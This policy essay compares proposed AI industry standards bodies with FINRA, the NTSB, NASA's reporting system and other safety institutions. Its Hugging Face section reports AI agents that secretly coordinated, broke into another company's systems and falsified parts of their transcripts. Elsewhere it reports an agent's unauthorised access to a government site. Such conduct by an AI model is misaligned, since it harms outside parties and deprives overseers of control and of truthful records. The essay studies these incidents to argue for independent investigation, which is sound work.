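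INPO worked on exactly these things, but the trend has several other possible explanations. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, staff became more experienced, and some of the worst plants closed. Economic changes also mattered. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that when states exposed plants to market prices and larger companies bought them, the plants produced about 10% more electricity. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so, as with the NRC's reforms, there is no comparison group. Peach Bottom is therefore more useful than the national trend, because Rees could follow INPO's influence on particular decisions. However, his account also shows how much INPO relied on the NRC.

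### From the Frontier Model Forum to a Standards Authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities, publish technical advice and fund safety research. The forum does not inspect, rate or punish its members, so it provides little peer oversight.

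In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, proposed a stronger organisation in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. AI companies would fund a standards body backed by the American government. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, its board would consist mostly of independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt.

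Hassabis told Axios that he also wanted the body to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with power to block a model from the first day.

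The White House considered a version of the idea and drafted an executive order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the order failed because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

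On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead with a joint safety group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said how the group would enforce its standards. The planners had also not decided whether it should test models itself, which could duplicate testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

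ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive. Others under discussion for senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. 李 adds that Paul Christiano was a possible scientific adviser, though he sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI and so would help set standards for his own organisation. None of these people is known mainly for safety work in another high-hazard industry. By 4 December 2026 the companies had announced neither a launch nor a chief executive.

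### What FINRA has that the new body would lack

Both plans take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms, licenses the people who sell investments, watches for market manipulation and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees fund this work. Firms that sell investments to the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them.

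Two safeguards limit the industry's control of FINRA. Public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to brokers, must outnumber the industry's representatives on the board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its punishments and inspects its work.

Neither safeguard is complete. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that gradually change a board's priorities. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's own board found that its examiners had failed to act on repeated warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, partly because they were unsure whether they had authority over the products he sold. An AI body whose standards cover only biological and cyber risks could similarly overlook a danger outside those areas.

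A public supervisor also gives a private body legal powers that it might otherwise lack. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it thought a private organisation probably could not put a company out of business without the government making the final decision. An AI body that could keep models off the American market would probably face the same objection. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Fortune also relays a report that the White House draft would have given the SEC the job of supervising an AI body. But the SEC's staff specialise in securities, so it would have to hire experts in subjects such as biological weapons before it could question the AI body's judgement.

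The Standards Authority would start with neither a public supervisor nor compulsory membership. The table compares it with the other bodies.

| Body | Who examines members | How it can punish them | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its own staff and staff on loan from other plants | Pressure from other chief executives; costlier insurance | The NRC can close a plant |
| WANO | Reviewers from other operators | Mostly persuasion | Varies by country |
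| Center for Offshore Safety | Outside auditors | Little beyond pressure | Federal agencies regulate drilling |
| FINRA | Its own examiners | Fines, suspension and expulsion | The SEC supervises it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | No penalties | No supervisor |
| Hassabis's proposal | The body's own testers | Eventually, no release in the United States | The American government |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Not set out | No federal supervisor |

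### Are AI companies each other's hostages?

Some evidence from 2026 supports the first premise for AI. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government site for health statistics. On 10 November Australia announced that it would legislate safety and security obligations for every frontier AI company operating there, backed by "significant penalties". A new regulator would enforce the obligations, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). One company's failure could therefore bring new costs for all its rivals.

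But AI companies also compete for customers, so a rival's accident may help them. Zuckerberg relied on a similar idea when he rejected a coordinated slowdown. He said that trust would distinguish one company's models from another's, and that "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). If he is right, *G* is large and Meta has less reason to rescue a careless competitor. His argument works best for ordinary faults, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. After a catastrophe, governments would probably restrict the whole industry, and customers might not care which company had caused it.

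The leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accepted roughly the second premise, that they share a danger. Zuckerberg and Huang have not accepted that this danger calls for joint oversight. In the nuclear industry, nearly every owner accepted joint oversight within months of an accident that frightened all of them.

AI companies can probably satisfy the technical part of the third premise. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Elon Musk has since proposed that competitors test one another's models before release. INPO's reviews would be harder to copy than these tests, because an evaluator who spent two weeks inside a rival company might learn how it trains its models. The companies could use mixed teams like INPO's for less secret matters, such as how staff report incidents, and have examiners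 who work for none of them review training methods.

The small number of AI companies is also a problem, because an engineer from Anthropic who criticises OpenAI knows that OpenAI's engineers may soon examine Anthropic. Each side might then understate the other's faults, or exaggerate them to delay a competing model. This is less likely among the dozens of nuclear companies, where a plant's reviewers seldom come from a company that the plant's own staff will review next.

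The fourth premise is the weakest for AI. Tam explains in *United States* that Congress has not passed any of its proposals for compulsory audits or for suspending dangerous models, and that federal measures are mostly voluntary. State laws are binding, but none gives a regulator power as broad as the NRC's over a nuclear plant. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and if it accepted only auditors certified by the Standards Authority, the Authority could gain some influence. Even then, a company that refused to meet the standards would lose nothing by leaving the Authority unless an insurer, a large customer or a government required membership.

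### The critics and the case for speed

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reported. Other critics worry more that it will favour the companies that run it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would shut out new companies. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' safety concerns were "very genuinely held", but that cheaper rivals also threatened their business. Many of those rivals publish their models for anyone to download and change. A test that a developer can pass only by controlling access to its model would exclude all such models, even harmless ones.

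Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face the Authority's first round of evaluations, according to 李, though they might face later ones if their models reached its threshold. In that case, three companies would have written the standards for competitors who had no say in them. Giving open-source developers seats on the board, as Hassabis proposed, would reduce this risk.

Competition law sets another limit. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for an exemption while lobbying for new rules. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that several current and former officials think companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. The government already accepts that rivals may share technical information about cyberattacks. An agreement about when to release models or how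 fast to improve them is much riskier, because it could also keep prices high. The Authority could therefore write tests with fairly little legal risk, but would need clearer permission to organise a slowdown.

Zuckerberg has declined to take part in the standards body and reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He argues that liability for harm already gives companies enough reason to be careful, and he points out that Meta delayed its Muse agent on its own initiative to improve its security. Liability is a real incentive, but it weakens for the worst accidents, since a company cannot pay more than it owns and victims may struggle to prove which model harmed them. Meta says it already uses independent evaluators, however, and it signed the White House accord.

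The best argument for the Authority is that it could start soon. Experts have no settled way to assess frontier models, and a test can become useless within months as models improve. A body whose staff work with current models could revise a test quickly, while a law that named the test would go out of date. INPO was operating before Congress had decided how to reorganise the NRC. Companies could also adopt common definitions of an incident now, which would help any later regulator.

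Setting standards quickly carries a risk, because legislators who lack experts may copy the first ones they find. The Authority could lower that risk by publishing its tests and the reasons for each threshold, and by giving every standard an expiry date. It should also invite public bodies such as the American testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute to try the tests and report where the tests fail. Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, said at Buckingham Palace in December that AI raises deep questions that "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A simple way to apply that principle to the Authority would be to give public governors a majority, which the three companies could write into the founding rules without waiting for Congress.

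## Investigating accidents and collecting reports of near misses

The planned Standards Authority for AI would write rules for reporting incidents, but somebody would still have to investigate their causes. In American aviation, organisations that neither license aircraft nor punish pilots do this work. An investigator such as the NTSB explains an accident and recommends changes, whereas a prosecutor tries to prove in court that somebody broke the law. A reporting scheme collects accounts of mistakes and near misses, usually from the people involved, and looks for recurring dangers.

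One reason to separate investigation from regulation is that the regulator may have helped to cause the accident and could hardly judge its own part impartially. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilots managed to land. The NTSB investigated and recommended changes to the door and the floor. The head of the FAA, the regulator, accepted a verbal promise from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 the same type of door blew off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

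Fear of punishment is the other reason. Investigators often need to know what a pilot saw and believed, and a pilot who expects to lose a licence may not tell them. NTSB investigations therefore have no opposing sides and do not assign blame or liability, as the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* explains. The board's analysis and finding of probable cause are also inadmissible in court, according to the NTSB. This protects witnesses only partly, because lawyers can still use the facts in the report.

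If a crash turns out to be a crime, the FBI takes over the investigation from the NTSB. In December 1987 an airliner crashed in California, killing all 43 people on board. The crew had reported trouble by radio, so the FBI began its own inquiry alongside the NTSB's. The FBI took control within days, after learning that a former airline employee had shot the crew.

### How the NTSB works

The NTSB began in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. In 1974 Congress passed a law that made the board a separate agency from 1975. Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

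The NRC still investigates events that its own rules or inspections may have helped to cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* argues that this gives the NRC a conflict of interest that the NTSB no longer has. President Carter's decision to appoint outsiders to investigate Three Mile Island is consistent with this argument.

A major air crash investigation usually goes as follows:

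1. A "go team" of between three and more than a dozen NTSB specialists travels to the site under an investigator-in-charge.
2. Each specialist leads a group on one subject: the flight's history, the airframe, the engines, other aircraft systems, air traffic control, the weather, human performance, or how people survived or died.
3. Outside organisations, called parties, lend experts to the groups. They typically include the airline, the manufacturers and the unions, and the FAA is a party by law.
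4. Each group writes a factual report. The parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB publishes it.
5. NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties, who may publicly submit their own proposed findings.
6. The board's members debate the final report in public and vote on it.

The NTSB can recommend urgent changes before it finishes an investigation. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 off Long Island, killing 230 people. Later that year the board called for measures against explosive vapour in fuel tanks, four years before its final report.

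### The argument about the party system

The NTSB has about 400 staff and investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. It could not employ an expert on every engine and flight-control system, so it borrows experts from outside organisations, which join the investigation as parties. The NTSB says that being a party is "a privilege and confers no rights", and it bars lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants from the role.

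The obvious objection is that a manufacturer may have to pay enormous damages if its product caused the crash. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reports that Boeing told the TWA 800 investigators it had no studies on whether air-conditioning units near the fuel tank could create flammable vapour. Boeing did have such a study, but released it only after pressure from a senator and a freedom-of-information request. It blamed a misunderstanding between its commercial and military divisions. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, told Salon that he had met deliberate delays or misleading statements from parties "all the time".

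Norman Mineta, who had overseen the NTSB as a congressman, replied that the parties' interests balance each other. An airline protecting its pilots will look hard for a fault in the aircraft, and the manufacturer will look hard for pilot error. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, pointed out that Boeing had itself discovered and disclosed a flaw in the 737's rudder, which cost well over $100 million to fix.

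Mineta's argument works when several parties can examine the same evidence, but not when the evidence exists only in one company's files, as the Boeing study did, because the airline and the unions don't know what to ask for. The rudder case shows that a company can be honest at great cost, but nobody can count the flaws that companies did not disclose.

The NTSB commissioned the research organisation RAND to study the system. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that it works well in most circumstances despite its inherent conflicts of interest. Lebow told Salon that the board should also use experts from universities, NASA and the air force. These experts would be a sensible check on the manufacturers, but they would still need the manufacturers' documents. The NTSB can subpoena documents, though Salon reported that it rarely did.

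Staff shortages also make the board rely on the regulator. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* found that in roughly one in five fatal crashes the NTSB left the on-scene work to the FAA or others. If the FAA's own oversight contributed to one of those crashes, the separation that Congress created between the two agencies in 1974 is weaker than it appears.

### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

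The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead, because it knew aviation and had no power to punish anyone. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report and may telephone the sender for details. They then remove everything that identifies the sender. The sender receives a dated slip as proof of filing. NASA adds many of the anonymous reports to a public database and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards.

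If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, a pilot who has the slip can avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The conditions are strict:

- The pilot broke the rule by accident.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within ten days.

Pilots take part because reporting to NASA lowers the penalty they can expect. Suppose the FAA has a 5% chance of discovering a mistake anyway, and the penalty is $20,000. A pilot who says nothing faces an expected penalty of $1,000. Confessing to the FAA without protection raises this by $19,000, to the full $20,000. Reporting to NASA doesn't change the chance of discovery, but it removes the penalty, which saves the pilot $1,000 on average.

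NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The calculation also suggests that these reports are biased, because protection is most valuable when *d* is high. Pilots have more reason to report flying at the wrong altitude, which radar records, than a mistake that only they noticed. The reports are therefore useful for discovering dangers, but they are a poor measure of how common those dangers are.

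### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government also study accidents and near misses together. In 1997 a presidential commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team formed soon afterwards. Its members include the FAA, NASA, aircraft and engine makers, airline associations and pilots' unions. A government official and an industry representative co-chair it.

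The team's method has four steps:

1. Experts from the member organisations study groups of similar accidents, such as crashes into high ground, and list the problems in each.
2. They propose remedies, then score each one on how much it would have reduced the risk and how hard it would be to adopt.
3. Members agree on the most promising remedies and carry out their own parts, usually without waiting for new rules.
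4. The team checks whether members have made the changes and whether the risk has fallen.

At first the team relied on accidents. As these became rarer, it made more use of flight recordings and voluntary reports.

According to the team, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Luck could explain part of such a fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that airlines had six fatal crashes in one period and only one in an equally long later period, which is also a fall of 83%. If the risk had not changed, each of the seven crashes would have been equally likely to happen in either period. The chance that at most one would happen in the later period is

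(1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 8/128 ≈ 6%.

That is unlikely but far from impossible. A comparison that starts from unusually bad years also tends to show improvement, and in 1996 the ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes alone killed 340 people.

From February 2009 until January 2025, however, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person, and luck cannot easily explain that record. The team's work is one possible reason, but airlines also bought newer aircraft, and the FAA required better warnings of high ground, which the team had also recommended. As with the nuclear reforms after 1979, there is no comparison group to show how much the team added.

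### The Washington collision of 2025

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB investigated the collision for a year, and during that time the White House removed the board's vice chairman.

Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, describes in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* how the board's specialists found different parts of the cause. The helicopter's voice recorder showed that the crew had not received the word "circling" in a warning about the jet's path. A microphone switched on in the helicopter then blocked an instruction to pass behind the jet. Specialists in human performance found that one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, up to 12 aircraft at a time, although enough staff were present to split the work. An expert in engines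 or weather would probably have missed both the radio problems and the controller's workload.

The larger failure began years earlier, when the FAA put a helicopter route so close to the approach to one runway that a helicopter at its permitted height could pass about 75 feet below a landing jet. The NTSB found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times, or about twice a month. The FAA had these data but did not analyse them sufficiently or take timely action, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

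People at the airport had also noticed the danger. After one airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and abandoned its landing, a working group on helicopters recommended moving or removing the route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The aviation system had therefore done almost everything that advocates of near-miss reporting ask for, but the FAA did not act on the warning until after the collision, when it closed part of the route.

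The FAA had also failed to adopt earlier NTSB recommendations, including one for cockpit equipment that shows the positions of nearby aircraft. The NTSB found that this equipment could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Overall, the board says that recipients carried out 82% of the roughly 12,700 recommendations it has closed. But it has issued more than 15,500, so the share of all recommendations carried out is about

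0.82 × 12,700 / 15,500 ≈ 67%.

Some of the open recommendations are recent, so the final share should be higher. The transport secretary must respond within 90 days to each recommendation made to the department, but may refuse it. The working group's advice did not require even a response.

The army took little part in safety reporting and did not routinely monitor its helicopters' flight data. The NTSB asked the army to find out what stops its pilots from filing reports. It also asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and to keep a public database of them (NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*). The database would let journalists and airlines notice a dangerous route even if the FAA did not.

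### England's health safety investigator

England's health service copied aviation when it set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in 2017. Its first chief investigator, Keith Conradi, had run Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. In October 2023 the healthcare branch became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), with its own statute. Its investigators include clinicians, human-factors specialists and other safety scientists, some with experience in aviation or the armed forces. They study dangers that could recur in many hospitals and do not assign blame. The law generally forbids them to disclose what staff tell them, although the High Court can order disclosure.

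In July 2025 Penny Dash, a physician who chairs NHS England, published a review recommending that HSSIB's work move into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and rates hospitals and care homes. She found that too many organisations were issuing recommendations, often without estimating their cost. HSSIB had made a similar complaint in its 2024 report, *Recommendations but no action*. The government accepted Dash's proposal.

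A merger might reduce competing advice and give the investigators a partner with the power to enforce their recommendations. But a nurse who admits a mistake would be speaking to an employee of the hospital's inspector. The investigators would also have to criticise their own organisation if its inspectors had missed a danger. Dash proposed a distinct branch within the commission, which is close to the arrangement Congress ended for the NTSB. The merger requires an Act of Parliament, and HSSIB remains separate until one takes effect.

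### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

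OpenAI investigated the incident and invited three outsiders to study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

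On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

The agreement left out several important questions:

- how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training
- whether it was part of a broader pattern
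- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach extended, including a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems
- whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were adequate

Several researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Those episodes look like near misses, and an aviation investigator would want to know who had heard of them and how they responded. The agreement put those questions outside the inquiry's scope.

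| | NTSB investigation | Outside inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The NTSB, under its legal duty | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets the questions | The NTSB | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| Access to evidence | Can compel documents and testimony | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply |
| Professions | Specialists in engineering, operations, human performance and other fields | Three AI researchers |
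| Company's influence on the report | Checks facts and may submit its own findings | Could remove non-public information and suggest edits |
| Follow-up | Tracks each recommendation | OpenAI's remedies were out of scope |

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the inquiry. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that the worry that other companies might refuse to invite outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not need to worry about this.

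Another problem was the length of the transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators caught several of its errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The NTSB excludes parties to an investigation from its analysis, but here OpenAI's own model did much of the analysis. Future investigators could at least repeat the work with a competitor's model.

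A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI's terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's requirements for a thorough inquiry include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The party system suggests a workable division of labour, in which the company's engineers supply and check the facts while an outside body chooses the questions and writes the conclusions.

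### Reporting rules in California and the EU

Neither California nor the European Union requires such an investigation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier AI to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency agency, usually within 15 days. Much of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk. State officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI.

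The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. It makes seven proposals:

1. Make developers report near misses as well as incidents that cause harm.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and use inside the company.
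3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require better ways to identify who is running an AI agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and honest reports through trial "safe harbours", which protect those who report.
7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

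The Hugging Face incident supports several of these. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommended a regime limited to models already in use, which might have missed this incident because it happened during a test. OpenAI needed days to connect the attack with its own agents. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so developers should keep records where agents cannot alter them. A separate proposal called SAFE, backed by more than 120 organisations, lists nine kinds of evidence to preserve, including prompts, permissions and human approvals, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*.

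Near misses are harder to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm. Companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so requiring reports of every such event could overwhelm officials with trivial ones. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent reaches a system it has no permission to use, even if it does no damage. Companies and employees could report lesser events voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours a similar mix of compulsory and voluntary reports. Aviation already has one, with accidents reported to the NTSB and smaller mistakes to NASA.

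The safe harbour needs the most careful drafting. NASA's scheme protects individuals who make honest mistakes but excludes accidents and crimes. An AI version on the same terms would protect an engineer who reported a badly configured test, but would not excuse the company for a break-in. A company might still deserve a smaller fine for reporting quickly, since it holds most of the evidence and could otherwise wait to see whether the victim notices.

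GovAI's last proposal addresses the failure behind the Washington collision. The authority that receives a report could require the company to name the person responsible for each repair, set a deadline and publish any refusal with its reasons. The authority would also need staff who can check the repairs themselves, because a company that has just lost control of its agents may be wrong about whether it has fixed the problem.

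## Whether lessons from aviation, nuclear power and public health apply to AI

Proposals such as a duty to report near misses at AI companies borrow from older fields. Their supporters rely on an argument from analogy:

1. Safety bodies made aviation, nuclear power and public health safer.
2. We can tell which features of those bodies were responsible.
3. AI resembles these fields in the respects on which those features depend.
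4. AI safety bodies should therefore have the same features.

Lessons from these fields can apply to AI even if it differs from aircraft and viruses in most ways. Confidential reporting, for instance, helps where people know about dangers but fear punishment for mentioning them. Some engineers at AI companies are in that position, as some pilots are.

### Did safety bodies make these fields safer?

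Aviation offers the best evidence for the first premise. Commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown, according to *Book Review* (2017), which John Downer wrote for the LSE Review of Books about a study of airline safety. American airlines now fly several billion miles a year, so at that rate they would have thousands of fatal accidents annually, but in many recent years they have had none. Downer, who studies technological failure, credits a vast number of small improvements to aircraft and to the organisations that manage them.

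People usually choose successful programmes as models. The World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up that goal in 1969, although several countries had eliminated the disease. In 1967 it stepped up its campaign against smallpox, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. Anyone looking for a model of international cooperation is likely to pick the smallpox campaign. But smallpox was easier to eradicate because it caused a visible rash, animals did not carry it, and one vaccination gave years of protection. Someone who studied only that campaign might credit its organisers with success that was partly due to these features of the disease.

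Studying failures as well reduces this bias. Japan's nuclear regulator had inspectors and rules before Fukushima, and the American chemical industry had a safety programme, but both had serious weaknesses. The first premise still looks sound for aviation, where the improvement was enormous and lasted for decades. It is less certain for nuclear power, because meltdowns are too rare to show a clear trend.

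### Which features were responsible?

Safety bodies usually adopt several reforms at once, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island, so accident figures seldom show which of them worked. Copying the whole package would be expensive for a new AI body, but if it copies only part, it may leave out the reform that worked or separate reforms that work only together. In Gujarat, for example, random assignment and re-checks may have worked only in combination.

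Detailed case histories can provide evidence that national statistics cannot. For example, the reactor safeguards committee raised the boron problem, and NuScale then changed its design. Such a case is good evidence that expert questioning can work, but not evidence of how often it works.

Theories of organisational safety give only limited guidance on what to copy. According to Normal Accident Theory, accidents are unavoidable in some complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another. Researchers on High Reliability Organizations instead study how some organisations do dangerous work with few accidents. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticised this work for its narrow definitions, ambiguous concepts and confusion of reliability with safety. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS reliably did what its designers had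 specified, but it was acting on false data from a sensor. An AI agent that finished every task by breaking into other people's computers would also be reliable but unsafe.

Downer, in *Rational Accidents*, raises a different difficulty. Regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without such a failure to establish this at 95% confidence. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would take

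3,000,000,000 / (100 × 8,760) ≈ 3,400 years.

Tests and models alone therefore cannot establish such reliability, yet airliners appear to achieve it. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from a huge amount of time in service, including crashes. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide similar experience, so he disputes even the comparison between nuclear power and aviation. If he is right, aviation's success depended partly on changing designs slowly, which AI companies do not do.

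### Six differences between AI and the older fields

Researchers disagree about how closely AI rules should follow those of other dangerous industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches. Integrationists would transfer existing controls with minor changes. Researchers who take an empirical approach test established hazard analysis methods on AI, and have found that these reveal real dangers but need to be combined with continuous monitoring after release. Pluralists, including Kierans and colleagues, match each tool to a type of harm. The differences between AI and the older fields support the pluralists, because each difference makes some features of a safety body less effective without affecting others.

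The most obvious difference is the pace of change. Airlines fly the same basic design for decades, but AI companies replace their frontier models within months. This weakens both rules based on accident statistics and certificates issued on a single date. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, such certificates fail for systems that change between measurements. Inspecting the company remains useful because how its managers approve releases and respond to warnings probably changes more slowly than its models.

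Measurement is also harder for AI. Two inspectors who read the same pressure gauge will get nearly the same answer. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that evaluators often leave out the uncertainty in their results. A licence that depends on a numerical limit is therefore hard to defend, but an expert committee can still question a company's reasoning without an agreed number.

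The older industries also began without settled ways to measure safety. British authorities approved the Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1952, when engineers poorly understood how repeated pressurisation weakens a cabin. After two Comets broke up in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. According to Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, the future of nuclear technology looked as uncertain to the founders of international nuclear governance as AI's does now. The lack of settled tests for AI is therefore a poor reason to reject these industries' models entirely. But accidents such as the Comet crashes are a harmful way to improve tests, so an AI body should try to learn more from near misses.

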